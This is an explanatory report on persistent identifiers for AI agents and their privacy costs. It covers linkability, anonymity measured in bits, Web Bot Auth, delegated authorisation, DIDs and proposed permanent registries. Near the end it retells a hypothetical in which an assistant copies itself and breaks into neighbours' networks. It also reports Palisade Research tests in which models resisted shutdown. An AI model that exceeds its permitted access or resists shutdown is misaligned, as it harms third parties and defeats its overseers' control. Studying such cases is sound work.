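# Persistent identifiers for AI agents: accountability and tracking

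## What an agent identifier is, and how it can link a person's activities

An agent identifier is a value, such as a string of characters or a cryptographic key, that refers to an AI agent or to a person or organisation that uses or runs it. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as browsing, sending messages or making payments, with limited supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is whoever deploys and runs it, which may be the principal or a company that sells the agent as a product. Services are the websites, companies and other systems the agent contacts. An identifier is persistent if it stays the same across the agent's sessions, so that a service can link requests made on different days.

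More than half the traffic to websites that use Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages, is now automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). An agent stands between a website and its customer, and Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that see only intermediaries, which "strip user visibility". The website then bears the cost when somebody disputes an order or abuses a password, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). These problems have led to many proposals for a stable identifier that an investigator could use to trace a harmful action to someone accountable for it. But an identifier stable enough for that also lets services link together the other things a person does through the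 agent.

For example, a nurse named Ana might give her agent three errands in one week. On Monday it searches a job board for nursing posts with no night shifts. On Wednesday it searches a clinic's website for specialists who treat her chronic illness and for their earliest appointments. On Friday it searches a letting site for flats in her city that cost less than her current one and are available by the end of April.

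Each service alone learns little: that a nurse wants to change jobs, that someone has a certain illness, or that someone needs to cut their rent by spring. But if the agent shows all three the same identifier, say k4t9, their records can be matched when the companies compare them or a data broker buys all three sets. The combined profile describes a nurse with a chronic illness who is leaving a job and short of money, and a landlord might turn that person down. None of the records has a name at first, but Ana must give hers to the clinic when she books, and the identifier then links it to the other two records. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), guidance from the body that oversees the internet's architecture, describes how the same thing can happen with ordinary websites, where a site that never asks visitors to log in can learn their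 names by matching its logs with those of a site that does.

### What the identifier names

How much harm k4t9 can do depends on what it refers to, and the candidates differ a good deal.

| What the identifier names | Example | What a service learns from two matching records |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of a language model | Both requests came from software built on that model, which millions of people may use |
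| Product | Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots | Two customers of one product, or one customer twice |
| Operator | The company that runs the agent | The same company answers for both requests |
| Running instance | One copy of the agent, with its own instructions and memory | The same copy acted twice, probably for the same principal |
| Session | One continuous stretch of work | Both requests belong to one errand |
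| Principal | Ana, or her account | The same person stands behind both, whichever agent she used |

A coarse identifier, which shows a website only the agent product, protects Ana, but the website can then stop one abusive user only by blocking every customer of that product. Cooper and colleagues describe the same injustice among people who share one internet address, where one person's abuse gets everyone blocked. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's remedy is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled value that cannot easily be turned back into the original, so it can hide the account name. But if every site received the same hash for Ana, they could use it to join their records about her as well as they could with her name.

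Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *IDs for AI Systems* that identifiers should be given to instances. They define an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session and so close to the table's "session". They chose the instance because two instances of one system can behave quite differently if their users told them different things, an attacker hijacked one, or one malfunctioned. They also separate the identifier, a unique string, from attributes that may be attached to it, such as the operator's name, safety test results or a record of past incidents. Existing labels fall short of this proposal. The access tokens that software uses to reach an online service usually identify a user or a device, and only to that service. This makes an investigator's work harder, but it also protects Ana by default.

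It is also hard to say when two actions come from the same agent. A language model sits inside a structure of prompts, memory and other software, and *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) treats it as an open problem whether the whole remains one agent as those parts change. Writing about legal liability in *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often already an ensemble of instances running on several models. An identifier attached to an instance may therefore refer to nothing an hour later. This gives designers a reason to attach it to something that lasts, which means either the operator or the principal, the party whose privacy is at stake.

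In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) adds that the right level depends on the purpose of the identification. Deciding who pays for a botched booking, serving agents more efficiently, keeping out malicious traffic and protecting advertising income each require different information, and some may not require identifying the agent at all.

### Proving an identifier, and having permission

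An identifier that an agent merely states is an unverified claim, because any attacker can state the same one, as Chan and colleagues note. Identification means presenting an identifier, and authentication means proving that it belongs to whoever presents it. On the web, authentication usually relies on a digital signature, in which the agent's software signs its request with a secret key and the service checks the signature with a matching public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard of this type.

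Authorisation, which is separate from authentication, determines whether the agent may do what it asks to do. An authenticated agent may still have no right to cancel Ana's appointment. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) separates the two checks as "Who sent this?" and "What did the person allow?", and adds the service's own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. Reyzelman (2026) makes a similar point in *Intent, Not Identity*, arguing that the identity layer now being built for agents will show who is making a request but not whether to grant it.

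The separation matters for privacy because a service can also confirm that an agent has the authority to act without learning who granted it, as Flanagan points out. The letting site needs some assurance that k4t9 will not flood it with requests, and perhaps that a real customer is behind the agent, but it does not need to know that the customer is Ana. An identifier also cannot help a service in every case. Loosemore warns that some agents work inside the customer's own logged-in browser, where the service may be unable to tell the software from the customer. His limits on the action itself are meant for that case.

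### Linkability and its remedies

In this report, two actions are linkable if an observer can tell, with enough confidence to be useful, that they came from the same agent or principal. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), whose definitions much of this field uses, treats two messages as unlinkable if the observer's probability that one sender sent both is close to one divided by the number of possible senders. If a thousand people could equally well have sent the Monday and Friday requests, the job board and the letting site, even together, should have only about a one in a thousand chance of being right that the same person sent both. If both requests carry an identifier that only Ana's agent uses, that probability rises almost to one.

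Those thousand people are Ana's anonymity set, the group among whom an observer cannot tell which one acted. The set depends on what that observer already knows, so Ana may be one of a thousand candidates to the letting site but the only candidate to her bank. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that observers forget nothing, so the set for a given action can shrink but never grow. People who sign up for the agent next month don't help hide what Ana did this week. If the observer has reason to think Ana is ten times likelier than anyone else to have acted, adding another thousand improbable people to the set barely helps her.

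A pseudonym is an identifier that does not reveal its holder's name, and k4t9 is one. According to Cooper and colleagues, a pseudonym is strong when little personal data is attached to it, it is used in few contexts, and new actions get fresh pseudonyms. Pairwise pseudonyms and rotation both apply these principles. A pairwise pseudonym stays the same for one service but is different for every other, so the clinic would recognise its returning patient, but its identifier for that patient would not match the job board's. Rotation replaces an identifier at intervals, which splits up even a single service's record. However, it also lets an abuser return with a clean record, and it fails if another linking detail stays the same. For example, a payment card number used before and after the switch ties the old identifier to the new one.

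### Who might be watching

How well these remedies work depends on the observer. A service that Ana uses repeatedly can build a history of her visits even under a pairwise pseudonym, and only rotation interrupts it. Services that pool their records need a shared value to match them. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) uses the term "universal join keys" for numbers such as the American Social Security number, which people keep for life and share widely. A join key is the column a database uses to match rows in one table with rows in another. An agent identifier that every service receives would work the same way, and pairwise pseudonyms address this directly by giving each service a different value.

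A third observer is anyone who can watch network traffic, such as an internet provider. Encryption hides the content of Ana's requests from them, but they can still see the timing, size and destination. Identifiers can be visible to them too. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a feature for resuming encrypted connections, in which the two sides exchanged a session number before encryption began, so anyone watching the connection could link one visit to the next.

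The issuer, which gives out the identifier and vouches for it, can also track Ana's agent. If each service asks the issuer to confirm k4t9 when the agent uses it, the issuer ends up with a list of every service the agent has used, even if each one receives a different pseudonym. Palakodety therefore requires that a person be able to prove an identifier is valid without involving the issuer.

The model provider, the company whose servers run the agent's language model, is better placed than any of these to link Ana's activities. It receives her instructions and the contents of the pages the agent reads, because the model needs them to determine the next step. Whichever identifiers the agent presents to the job board or the clinic, the provider still receives this information unless Ana runs the model on her own machine.

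The state can legally obtain most of these records. Chan and colleagues note that a government could get identifiers through a legal investigation, and that a data breach could expose them to anyone. They suggest that if an identifier includes the user's real identity, perhaps only government authorities should be able to read that part. But they concede that anyone who obtains this information can pass it on.

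### Counting in bits

One can put a number on how far a fact narrows an anonymity set. If a share *p* of people have some trait, then learning that a person has it yields

bits = −log₂(*p*)

and each bit halves the set. A trait that half of all people share carries 1 bit; a trait of one person in 1,024 carries 10. To single out one person among 8 billion takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 32.9 bits, which people in the field round to 33. A primer from the digital-rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) shows how strongly rarity counts. On 2007 figures, knowing that somebody lived in the Beverly Hills postal area 90210, with 21,733 residents, gave 18.21 bits. A district of Louisville with 452 residents gave 23.81.

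Ana's three errands each reveal one fact about her. The letting site gets her city, where one in 1,000 of the world's people live (9.97 bits). The job board gets her occupation, nursing, which she shares with one person in 250 (7.97 bits). The clinic gets her illness, which affects one person in 4,000 (11.97 bits). These shares are invented but plausible. Separately, the facts leave 8 million, 32 million and 2 million candidates. If the traits are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely, the probabilities multiply and the bits add up to 29.9. Together, the traits then fit one person in a billion, or eight people on Earth, and three more bits would be enough to identify Ana.

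Ana's sex alone provides about 1 bit, since about half of all people are women. But if nine nurses in ten are women, it adds only −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits, for someone who already knows that she is a nurse. Dependence lowers the total because each new fact counts only for what the earlier facts had not revealed, so the correct *p* is the share among people who fit everything known so far. In EFF's example, a star sign provides 3.58 bits alone, 1.63 to someone who knows that the birthday falls in December, and none to someone who knows the date. The reduction holds on average but not for every individual. In the nurse example, a man's sex adds 3.3 bits because male nurses are unusual.

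Adding up bits can therefore overstate how well a set of facts identifies people. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives a total of 29.7 bits for an American's postal code, sex and date of birth, assuming the three are independent. Singling out one resident of the United States takes fewer than 29 bits, so by this total the three facts should identify everybody. Using the 1990 census, the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney found that they identified 87 per cent. The total is an average, and people in crowded postal areas have more neighbours with the same date of birth.

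### Company agents and personal agents

Whether a persistent identifier is intrusive depends on whose activities it links. If a retailer runs an agent that checks competitors' prices, the agent's identifier links thousands of visits, which reveal the retailer's commercial interest. Perhaps forty employees read the results, but none of them chose the pages. Meunier's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2025), an early draft standard for signed bot traffic, includes "Public Identity" and "No Human Correlation" among its privacy headings, and the two are easy to reconcile for a company's crawler. But a sole trader's business agent is nearly a personal one, and a company's agent may name a customer in its messages whatever identifier it carries.

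A personal agent's identifier may belong to only one person. If 80 million people use the same product as Ana, the product's name carries 6.6 bits and leaves her well hidden. An identifier for her own copy carries all 33 bits needed to single her out. It need not contain her name or anything else about her. Once one service knows who she is, a random string that always accompanies her identifies her as well as her name would. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes Cloudflare, which sees little difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a human who books them by hand, and says that "Both need anonymity".

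Flanagan argues that agents increase the privacy risk further, because an agent's requests can reveal what a person was trying to accomplish, the constraints they were under and the decisions they were willing to delegate. A browsing record might show that someone visited several airline websites, whereas an agent's instructions might be to find a flight that accommodates a particular medical condition, costs less than a certain sum and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. People don't have to state such reasons when they browse, but they have to tell an agent, and engineers are now working out how agents should pass intent and delegated authority to services. Flanagan worries that the information exchanged to establish trust in the software could unintentionally identify its user.

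Flanagan argues about what could happen and does not measure how much of a person's reasoning reaches services today. A careful agent could withhold most of it. Ana's agent can ask for flats without mentioning her illness or her job. But to get useful answers from the letting site, it has to give the rent she can afford and the date she has to move by, and the site can store both under k4t9.

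## How agent identifiers are issued, shown and checked

Someone has to give Ana's agent the identifier k4t9 before any service can store it. In most designs, the agent's operator registers with an issuer, generates a key, receives a credential and presents it to services. The services check and log the credential, and eventually stop accepting it. Different parties handle these steps, and most of them learn something about Ana or her agent.

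### From registration to revocation

The issuer decides how much proof to require at registration, and some issuers require none. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools, has allowed any program to register with a server and collect credentials automatically. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains common login standards, calls this a critical security flaw. Nobody can trace such a program to a developer or company, and an attacker can flood the server with registrations. A stricter issuer avoids these problems but holds the information that ties an identifier to a person. In the registry that *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes, the company that enrols agents holds the operator's email address, if there is one, and logs of when the agent authenticated.

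The agent's software also generates a public key and a secret key. The public key goes to the issuer or onto a web page. The secret key should stay where it is, because a thief who copies it can pose as the agent until somebody notices. Drake proposes keeping the secret key in a security chip that signs with it but never releases it, though Drake acknowledges that malware on the machine can still make the chip sign messages for an attacker.

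Next the issuer signs a credential, such as a statement that this public key belongs to a certain company's agent. Chan and colleagues list three possible attacks. An attacker can alter the credential on its way to the service, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption in transit prevents the alteration, and checking the issuer's signature exposes the forgery. To prevent misuse of a genuine credential, the credential must be tied to the agent's messages, so in several designs the agent signs each request. These protections still depend on the issuer, because anyone who steals its signing key can forge credentials for every agent the issuer has enrolled.

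When the agent presents its credential, the service learns everything written on it, including details the service doesn't need. How the service checks the credential determines who else learns of the visit. If the clinic has a copy of the issuer's public key, it can check Ana's credential without contacting anyone, but it may then accept a credential that the issuer withdrew an hour ago. Drake suggests that services needing fresher information accept only very short-lived credentials, make the agent authenticate again, or query the issuer at every request. If the clinic queried the issuer, the issuer would learn each time Ana's agent contacted the clinic.

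The service then logs the request. South points out that many services now record an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it, so the clinic can't tell whether Ana or her agent cancelled an appointment. Separate log entries for the person and the agent would let the clinic tell who acted. They would also show the clinic which of her affairs Ana delegates.

South distinguishes revoking an identifier, which ends its use, from removing the agent's registration altogether. If an issuer cancels a hijacked agent's current credentials but leaves its registration in place, the attacker may have a way back in. Removal has to reach every service that trusted the agent, and even then it affects only future requests. The job board, for example, still has its old records under k4t9.

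### What an ID would contain, and who would want one

Chan and colleagues propose what an ID should contain but don't prescribe the technology. Their identifier has one part for the AI system, which every instance shares, and another for the particular instance. An instance is roughly a chat session, so Ana's three errands would carry three different identifiers if she opened a new chat for each. If she reloaded Monday's chat on Wednesday, Chan and colleagues suggest that the operator keep the old identifier, because the earlier conversation may help explain what the agent does next. The job board and the clinic could then match their records.

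Besides test results and past incidents, an ID may list the instructions the agent runs under and any agents that created it or that it created. For a first version, Chan and colleagues would include only a description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and links to the instance's "ancestors" and "descendants". In their example of how the links would help, a user tells an agent to defraud people, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps at several companies, to make the phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses, and Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time in this case. A user can also avoid the links by copying text from one session into another by hand.

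An operator has little to gain from volunteering an ID, so Chan and colleagues consider how the parties an agent deals with could press for one. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent moves a large sum. Services could slow down agents that have none, or demand one from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. Large companies could avoid dealing with unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues compare this with HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

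For now they recommend only limited trials, mainly for payments and for contacting people, and they would let agents without IDs keep using services. But they think agents with IDs may eventually deal mostly with each other, which would leave users little choice about whether their agents carry one. People who run an agent on their own computer, with no company to issue an ID, could be locked out.

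The information on an ID can also be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of its GPT-4 model without updating the system's published description. People can lend their IDs, and if verification is weak, a criminal's agent can pose as somebody else's. An innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

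On privacy, they observe that the times and activities in an incident report might help someone identify the user. The operator's internal list of which account used which ID is open to the same data breaches and government demands as the ID itself. Services could also record an ID wherever it appears, as they do with cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a browser. The researchers worry that companies would rank users by what they found, or that advertisers and political campaigns would try to steer people through their long-running agents. These are possibilities rather than findings, and a personal assistant such as Ana's is the closest example of such a long-running agent.

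### One signed web request

Web Bot Auth, the standard that Meunier and Major are drafting, has the narrower aim of letting websites recognise returning automated visitors. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing method for signing chosen parts of a web request. Suppose the operator of Ana's agent publishes its public keys at assistant.example, and on Friday the agent requests flat listings from the letting site.

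The agent adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with a request. Signature-Agent gives the address where the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers and when it expires. The third header holds the signature itself. The signature is required to cover very little of what Ana's agent is asking for.

| Part of the request | In Ana's case | Does the minimum signature cover it? |
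|---|---|---|
| Site addressed | lettings.example | Yes |
| Where to find the keys | assistant.example | Yes |
| Signing and expiry times, and a hash of the public key | Valid for five minutes | Yes |
| Type of request | Fetch a page | No, but the agent can add it |
| Page and search terms | Flats below a certain rent, free by the end of April | No, but the agent can add them |
| Content sent with the request | None for a search; a filled-in form for an application | No, but the agent can add a hash of it |

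The letting site reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches a list of keys over an encrypted connection from a fixed location at assistant.example. It checks the signature with the key that matches the hash in the request. The operator can see that the site checks signatures, but the site keeps a copy of the list for later visits, so it doesn't contact the operator about every request.

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at assistant.example signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether Ana authorised the request. The minimum signature doesn't prove that the agent sent this particular request, because anyone who sees the headers can attach them to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Encryption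 hides the headers from most outsiders, but a company that relays traffic for the site may see them. An agent can limit this reuse by also signing the type of request, the page and a hash of the content.

An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". They do not define a way to revoke a key. Instead, an operator that loses a key deletes it from the list, and each website stops accepting it when its copy of the list expires. In one of their examples, the copy expires after a day.

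This permits more tracking if assistant.example stands for Ana's agent alone than if it stands for a company's whole fleet. Meunier and Major expect the company that provides the agents to own the signing key. The letting site and the clinic then learn only that both visitors used the same product, which doesn't single Ana out among its 80 million customers. The draft's privacy section warns that sites could use a key tied to one person for tracking, and recommends keys that represent a company or a role.

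The format nevertheless allows personal identifiers. Keys can be published at any page on a domain, so an operator could give each customer a separate page. In one example in the draft, "Alice's agent" signs under an address that contains the name Alice. Meunier and Major also recommend a unique pair of keys for each automated client, to make attribution easier. If an operator counted every customer's copy as a client, Ana's requests would all carry the hash of her own key, even under an address she shared with every other customer. Regular key changes would stop the hash from linking all her requests. A personal address would still link them, because the address stays the same when the keys change so that websites can keep recognising the agent.

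### Naming the person and the agent separately

A signature from assistant.example does not prove that Ana gave the agent permission. To prove that, South recommends delegated authorisation based on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. Ana logs in and approves certain actions, such as viewing and booking appointments. An authorisation server then issues a token, a short signed credential that the agent shows the clinic with each request. The token names Ana in one field and the agent in another, so the clinic can check what she permitted and log who did what.

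The clinic already knows Ana, so it learns little from the field that identifies her in the token. But if her job board and letting site receive the same value in that field, they could match their records about her. A pairwise pseudonym, which gives each service a different value, would prevent this. A single provider whose authorisation server handles logins for many services could also list her approvals across them. If each service runs its own server, none can see all her approvals.

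Delegation becomes harder to control when agents hire other agents. Ana's agent might pass the search for a specialist to a medical search agent, which needs to see appointment times but should not be able to cancel anything. Ana's agent can ask the authorisation server for a narrower token, which the server can easily cancel later, but each hand-off then takes longer and leaves a record on the server. Newer token formats, called Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent make a restricted copy without contacting anyone. However, if Ana later withdraws her permission, the cancellation may not reach every copy. South calls this problem "largely unsolved". Services can notify each other when a user revokes access, and an issuer can limit the damage done before the cancellation arrives by restricting how often a token works, for example to five searches.

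People may also approve too much. If an agent asks permission for every action, South expects users to start accepting the requests by reflex. One remedy is for the user to agree to a broader rule in advance, such as a spending limit, so that the agent asks again only for unusual actions.

South recognises that the records needed for an audit can also be used to follow a person across services. The paper suggests using anonymous credentials to prove a permission without revealing an identity, but says that fitting them into existing login standards and regulations remains a significant challenge.

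### Identifiers that the agent controls itself

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are meant to work without the mutually trusted server that delegated authorisation relies on. A DID is an identifier whose holder controls the matching keys. A service can check this by looking up the public key and asking the holder to sign something. This check shows only that the same keyholder has returned. Further facts come from verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder keeps and shows directly. For example, a professional body could certify that the person behind a DID is a registered nurse. Ana's agent could then show that credential to the job board, which wouldn't need to contact the professional body.

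South describes one of several models for agent identity, in which every agent instance has a globally unique identifier, perhaps a DID, and manages its own keys. This lets agents from different companies deal with each other without a shared login provider. But if Ana's agent shows the same DID everywhere, services can match it as easily as k4t9. Using a separate DID for each service would avoid this, as long as the credentials attached to the DIDs don't share a number or name.

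When an agent makes a payment, the service may want more than an identifier. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's instruction becomes a signed "Intent Mandate" and the approval of a particular purchase becomes a "Cart Mandate". The agent can sign the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets conditions the user set earlier. Both mandates are often verifiable credentials tied to the user's identity. They give a shop good evidence in a dispute, and they also record what the customer asked for and on what terms.

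### Identifiers meant to last for an agent's whole life

Two proposals go much further towards permanence. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. An individual draft is "not endorsed by the IETF and has no formal standing", according to the IETF's notice on an earlier one, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* by Meunier and Major (2026). The May and June 2026 versions of the two proposals were due to expire on 24 November and 3 December.

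*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) specifies identifiers for AGTP, a proposed protocol for agent traffic. A document created when the agent is set up names its owner, and a hash of that document becomes the Agent-ID. The agent sends this ID with every request for as long as it operates, together with an Owner-ID that leads to the legal identity of the person or organisation responsible. The Owner-ID may be a national identity number where the law allows it. Each action produces a signed record that contains a hash of the agent's previous record. If someone later removes or alters a record, the hashes no longer match, and an auditor can detect the change.

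This would give investigators strong evidence and Ana's three services two ways to match their records. Hood's privacy section says that someone with access to enough records "can construct a behavioral profile". The proposed remedies are to replace a person's Owner-ID with a pseudonym, or to give the person several agents with separate Owner-IDs. A pseudonym that stays the same everywhere would still let the services match their records. Separate Owner-IDs would prevent that, but Ana would have to keep her errands separate herself.

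Hood also discusses the European right to have personal data erased, which is hard to reconcile with records that nobody may change. One suggestion is to blank out the personal fields and keep the rest of the chain. But each record's identifier is a hash of the entire signed record, so blanking a field would ordinarily change the hash and break the chain. Hood leaves the mechanism for later work. Revoked Agent-IDs also remain in every old record, because the registry only marks them as revoked.

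In the April 2026 version of the draft, Drake ties an agent's identity to hardware. The agent enrols using a security chip that has a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. The enrolling company, called a registrar, checks the certificate and looks up in a central registry whether the chip already has an identity. It then sends a challenge that only that chip can decrypt, and issues the credentials once the agent returns the right answer. Someone who wants a thousand hardware-backed identities must therefore obtain a thousand devices. Agents without a chip can join at a lower level of trust.

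A chip can only ever have one identity in a registry's namespace. Even if Ana had retired her old laptop's identity, whoever bought the laptop could not enrol it there under a new one. This stops an abuser from escaping a bad record by registering again. A registrar can disable a lost device, and a service can stop trusting a registrar, but the identifier and its history remain, a principle Drake calls "Identity is Never Revoked".

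Drake's privacy section openly favours identification. Drake argues that people deserve pseudonyms because of their dignity and freedom of expression, and that these reasons do not apply to machines. This argument is more convincing for a delivery robot than for Ana's agent, because the agent's searches are about her health and money, even if the agent itself may have no interest in privacy. The design identifies hardware rather than the software running on it, so an agent on Ana's own laptop would carry an identifier close to a personal one. On a company's server, many customers' agents might share one chip's identifier.

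The draft includes some protections. The registrar must delete most logs of the credentials it issues within 24 hours, and the public directory leaves out the operator's email address. An agent may also prove it has a certified chip without giving its identifier, and Drake tells services not to ask for the identifier when that proof is enough. A letting site that only wanted to limit floods of requests could follow this advice, but the draft doesn't require it to.

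### Adoption and standards in late 2026

Web Bot Auth has the most support of these designs. South reported in October 2025 that Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, was working on it with Cloudflare and Vercel, two companies that deliver websites. In 2025 OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests, under one address for the whole product. An agent that works inside a customer's own browser generally sends what the browser sends, without a signature. Most web requests are still unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn websites not to treat a missing signature as evidence of whether a visitor is human or has something to hide.

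The standard is unfinished. On 1 September 2026 Meunier and Major published the first version under the name of an IETF working group, which means the group has adopted it but the IETF has not approved it. According to *web-bot-auth*, a blogger's guide to the protocol, the group had planned to send its specifications for final review by 30 April. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish its agent's purpose and expected request rate alongside its keys.

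The American standards agency NIST issued a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026 and invited comments. The paper is a step towards a project and doesn't set a standard. South also applies older NIST guidance on access control to agents. That guidance separates the software that intercepts a request from the software that decides whether to allow it, but doesn't supply an identifier.

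Drake's registry is barely past the testing stage. Drake reports just over 20 test identities and an email service for agents with 309 accounts. The same company runs the registrar, the email service and the only other service listed as accepting the identifiers. An identifier that only one company issues and accepts can't yet link much activity, so the tracking risk of the permanent designs depends on many services adopting them.

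| Design | What the identifier names | Lifetime | Who can link actions | How revocation works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | One instance, roughly a chat session | The session, or longer if the user reloads it | Services that compare IDs from one session; the operator across all sessions | Services block the ID; the operator can shut down the instance |
| Web Bot Auth with a company address | The operator's fleet | As long as the operator keeps the address | Services can link visits to the product, not to one customer | None defined; a deleted key fails once services refresh their copies |
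| Web Bot Auth with a personal address | One customer's agent | As long as the address lasts, even if the keys change | Any services that compare records | Same as for a company address |
| Delegated authorisation | The person and the agent, separately | Until the token expires or the user withdraws permission | The service; other services if they receive the same value; a shared authorisation server | The server cancels the token, but restricted copies may survive |
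| DID with verifiable credentials | Whatever the holder chooses, such as one agent | Until the holder stops using it | Services that see the same DID or matching details in credentials | The issuer withdraws a credential; the holder can keep the DID |
| AGTP identifiers | One agent and its owner | The agent's working life; records remain afterwards | Every service that receives them, and anyone with access to the records | The registry marks the agent as revoked; the identifier stays |
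| Hardware-anchored registry | An agent tied to one or more devices | Permanent | Every service that receives the identifier | Registrars disable devices; nobody can revoke the identity |

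## What accountability needs from an identifier

Hood and Drake both propose identifiers that stay with an agent wherever it goes, but few of the reasons for identifying agents require this. Accountability involves at least six tasks, which differ in how long an identifier must last and how many services must see it.

| Job | The least that will do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding who is responsible after harm | An identifier valid for one action, if somebody can trace it to a name | The letting site receives a forged application and wants to know who sent it |
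| Stopping an agent in progress | None to cut it off at one service; one that lasts for the errand to halt it everywhere | The clinic drops a connection, or the operator cancels the whole errand |
| Refusing a repeat offender | An identifier stable at one service | The job board turns away someone who sent it fake applications last month |
| Limiting how many agents one party runs | An identifier stable at one service that stands for the principal | A ticket seller lets each customer put one agent in the queue |
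| Building a reputation | An identifier stable at one service, or stable everywhere if other services are to look up the record | A wholesaler gives credit to a buyer's agent that has always paid on time |
| Proving authority for a contract | An identifier valid for one action | The letting site checks that Ana allowed her agent to pay a deposit |

An identifier can be traceable without being stable. Suppose the issuer gave Ana's agent a new random value for every request and kept a list of them. If the letting site received a forged application, it could report the value, and the issuer could look up the sender. The letting site, the job board and the clinic would each hold different values, so they could not use them to link her errands. But the issuer would still have a record of all three. An investigator who suspected one person of fifty small frauds would also have to ask the issuer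 about fifty values.

Bans and limits fail if an offender can simply get another identifier, so the issuer has to know whom it has already enrolled, even if the service never finds out. A pairwise pseudonym lets a job board recognise someone it banned last month, provided the issuer won't give that person a second one for the same site. For a limit on numbers, the pseudonym has to be tied to the principal rather than to each agent. Otherwise, a ticket tout with a thousand agents could give each one its own genuine identifier and take a thousand places in the queue.

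Reputation is the only job that has an obvious use for an identifier every service sees, because a record earned with one seller is more useful if others can look it up. Ana would gain little from this, since she rents a flat every few years and a landlord will care about her references rather than her agent's. A retailer whose agents place orders all day would gain more, and its order history exposes less of anyone's private life.

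For a contract, the seller needs proof that the principal authorized this particular commitment. If sellers also want recourse when payment fails, the proof must be traceable to someone they can sue. A seller paid in advance often doesn't need that traceability.

### Which person, and which agent

Most of these jobs require someone to establish which agent acted or for whom. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. These agents consult MeshBoost, an AI service that maps networks. Three months later the FBI calls because the house has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The agents got in by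 means such as default passwords. By then the open-source agents no longer exist. An agent that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody claims that agent.

Arbel and colleagues split the problem in two. One part, which they call thin identity, ties every action of an agent to a human principal, much as banking rules tie a payment to a customer. Fraudsters will try to hide this link, and even honest users have some reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because they could be sued over what an agent does. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

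Thick identity is the harder question of what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need an answer because penalties for principals often won't prevent harm. They compare an agent's user to Wal-Mart when one of its employees goes on a killing spree. The law can hold the company liable if a manager ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it, but often only the employee knew about the attack beforehand. So they want the law to be able to penalise the agent as well, for example by taking money it needs for its goal. Their argument assumes that agents will change course to avoid penalties, but not that they are conscious. Their evidence comes from experiments and an interactive simulation. No court has yet tried penalising a working agent.

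A penalty doesn't deter misconduct if it falls on the wrong unit. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, Anna will accept the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one. Similarly, the assistant's seventeen copies may be one agent or seventeen, depending on whether they share a goal.

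Outsiders can only infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, because nobody can yet read them reliably from the model's internal numbers. Agents built on different companies' models may share a goal, and copies of the same model may compete if their instructions differ. Some models seem to treat their copies as relevant to their own survival. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them the machine held their only copy.

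Most of the six jobs don't require a theory of what counts as one agent. A service can ban Ana, limit her to one agent or hold her to a contract without deciding how many agents she has. Reputation is harder to handle without such a theory, because an agent's record of prompt payment is a poor guide to its behavior after its operator changes the model.

### A company for agents to run

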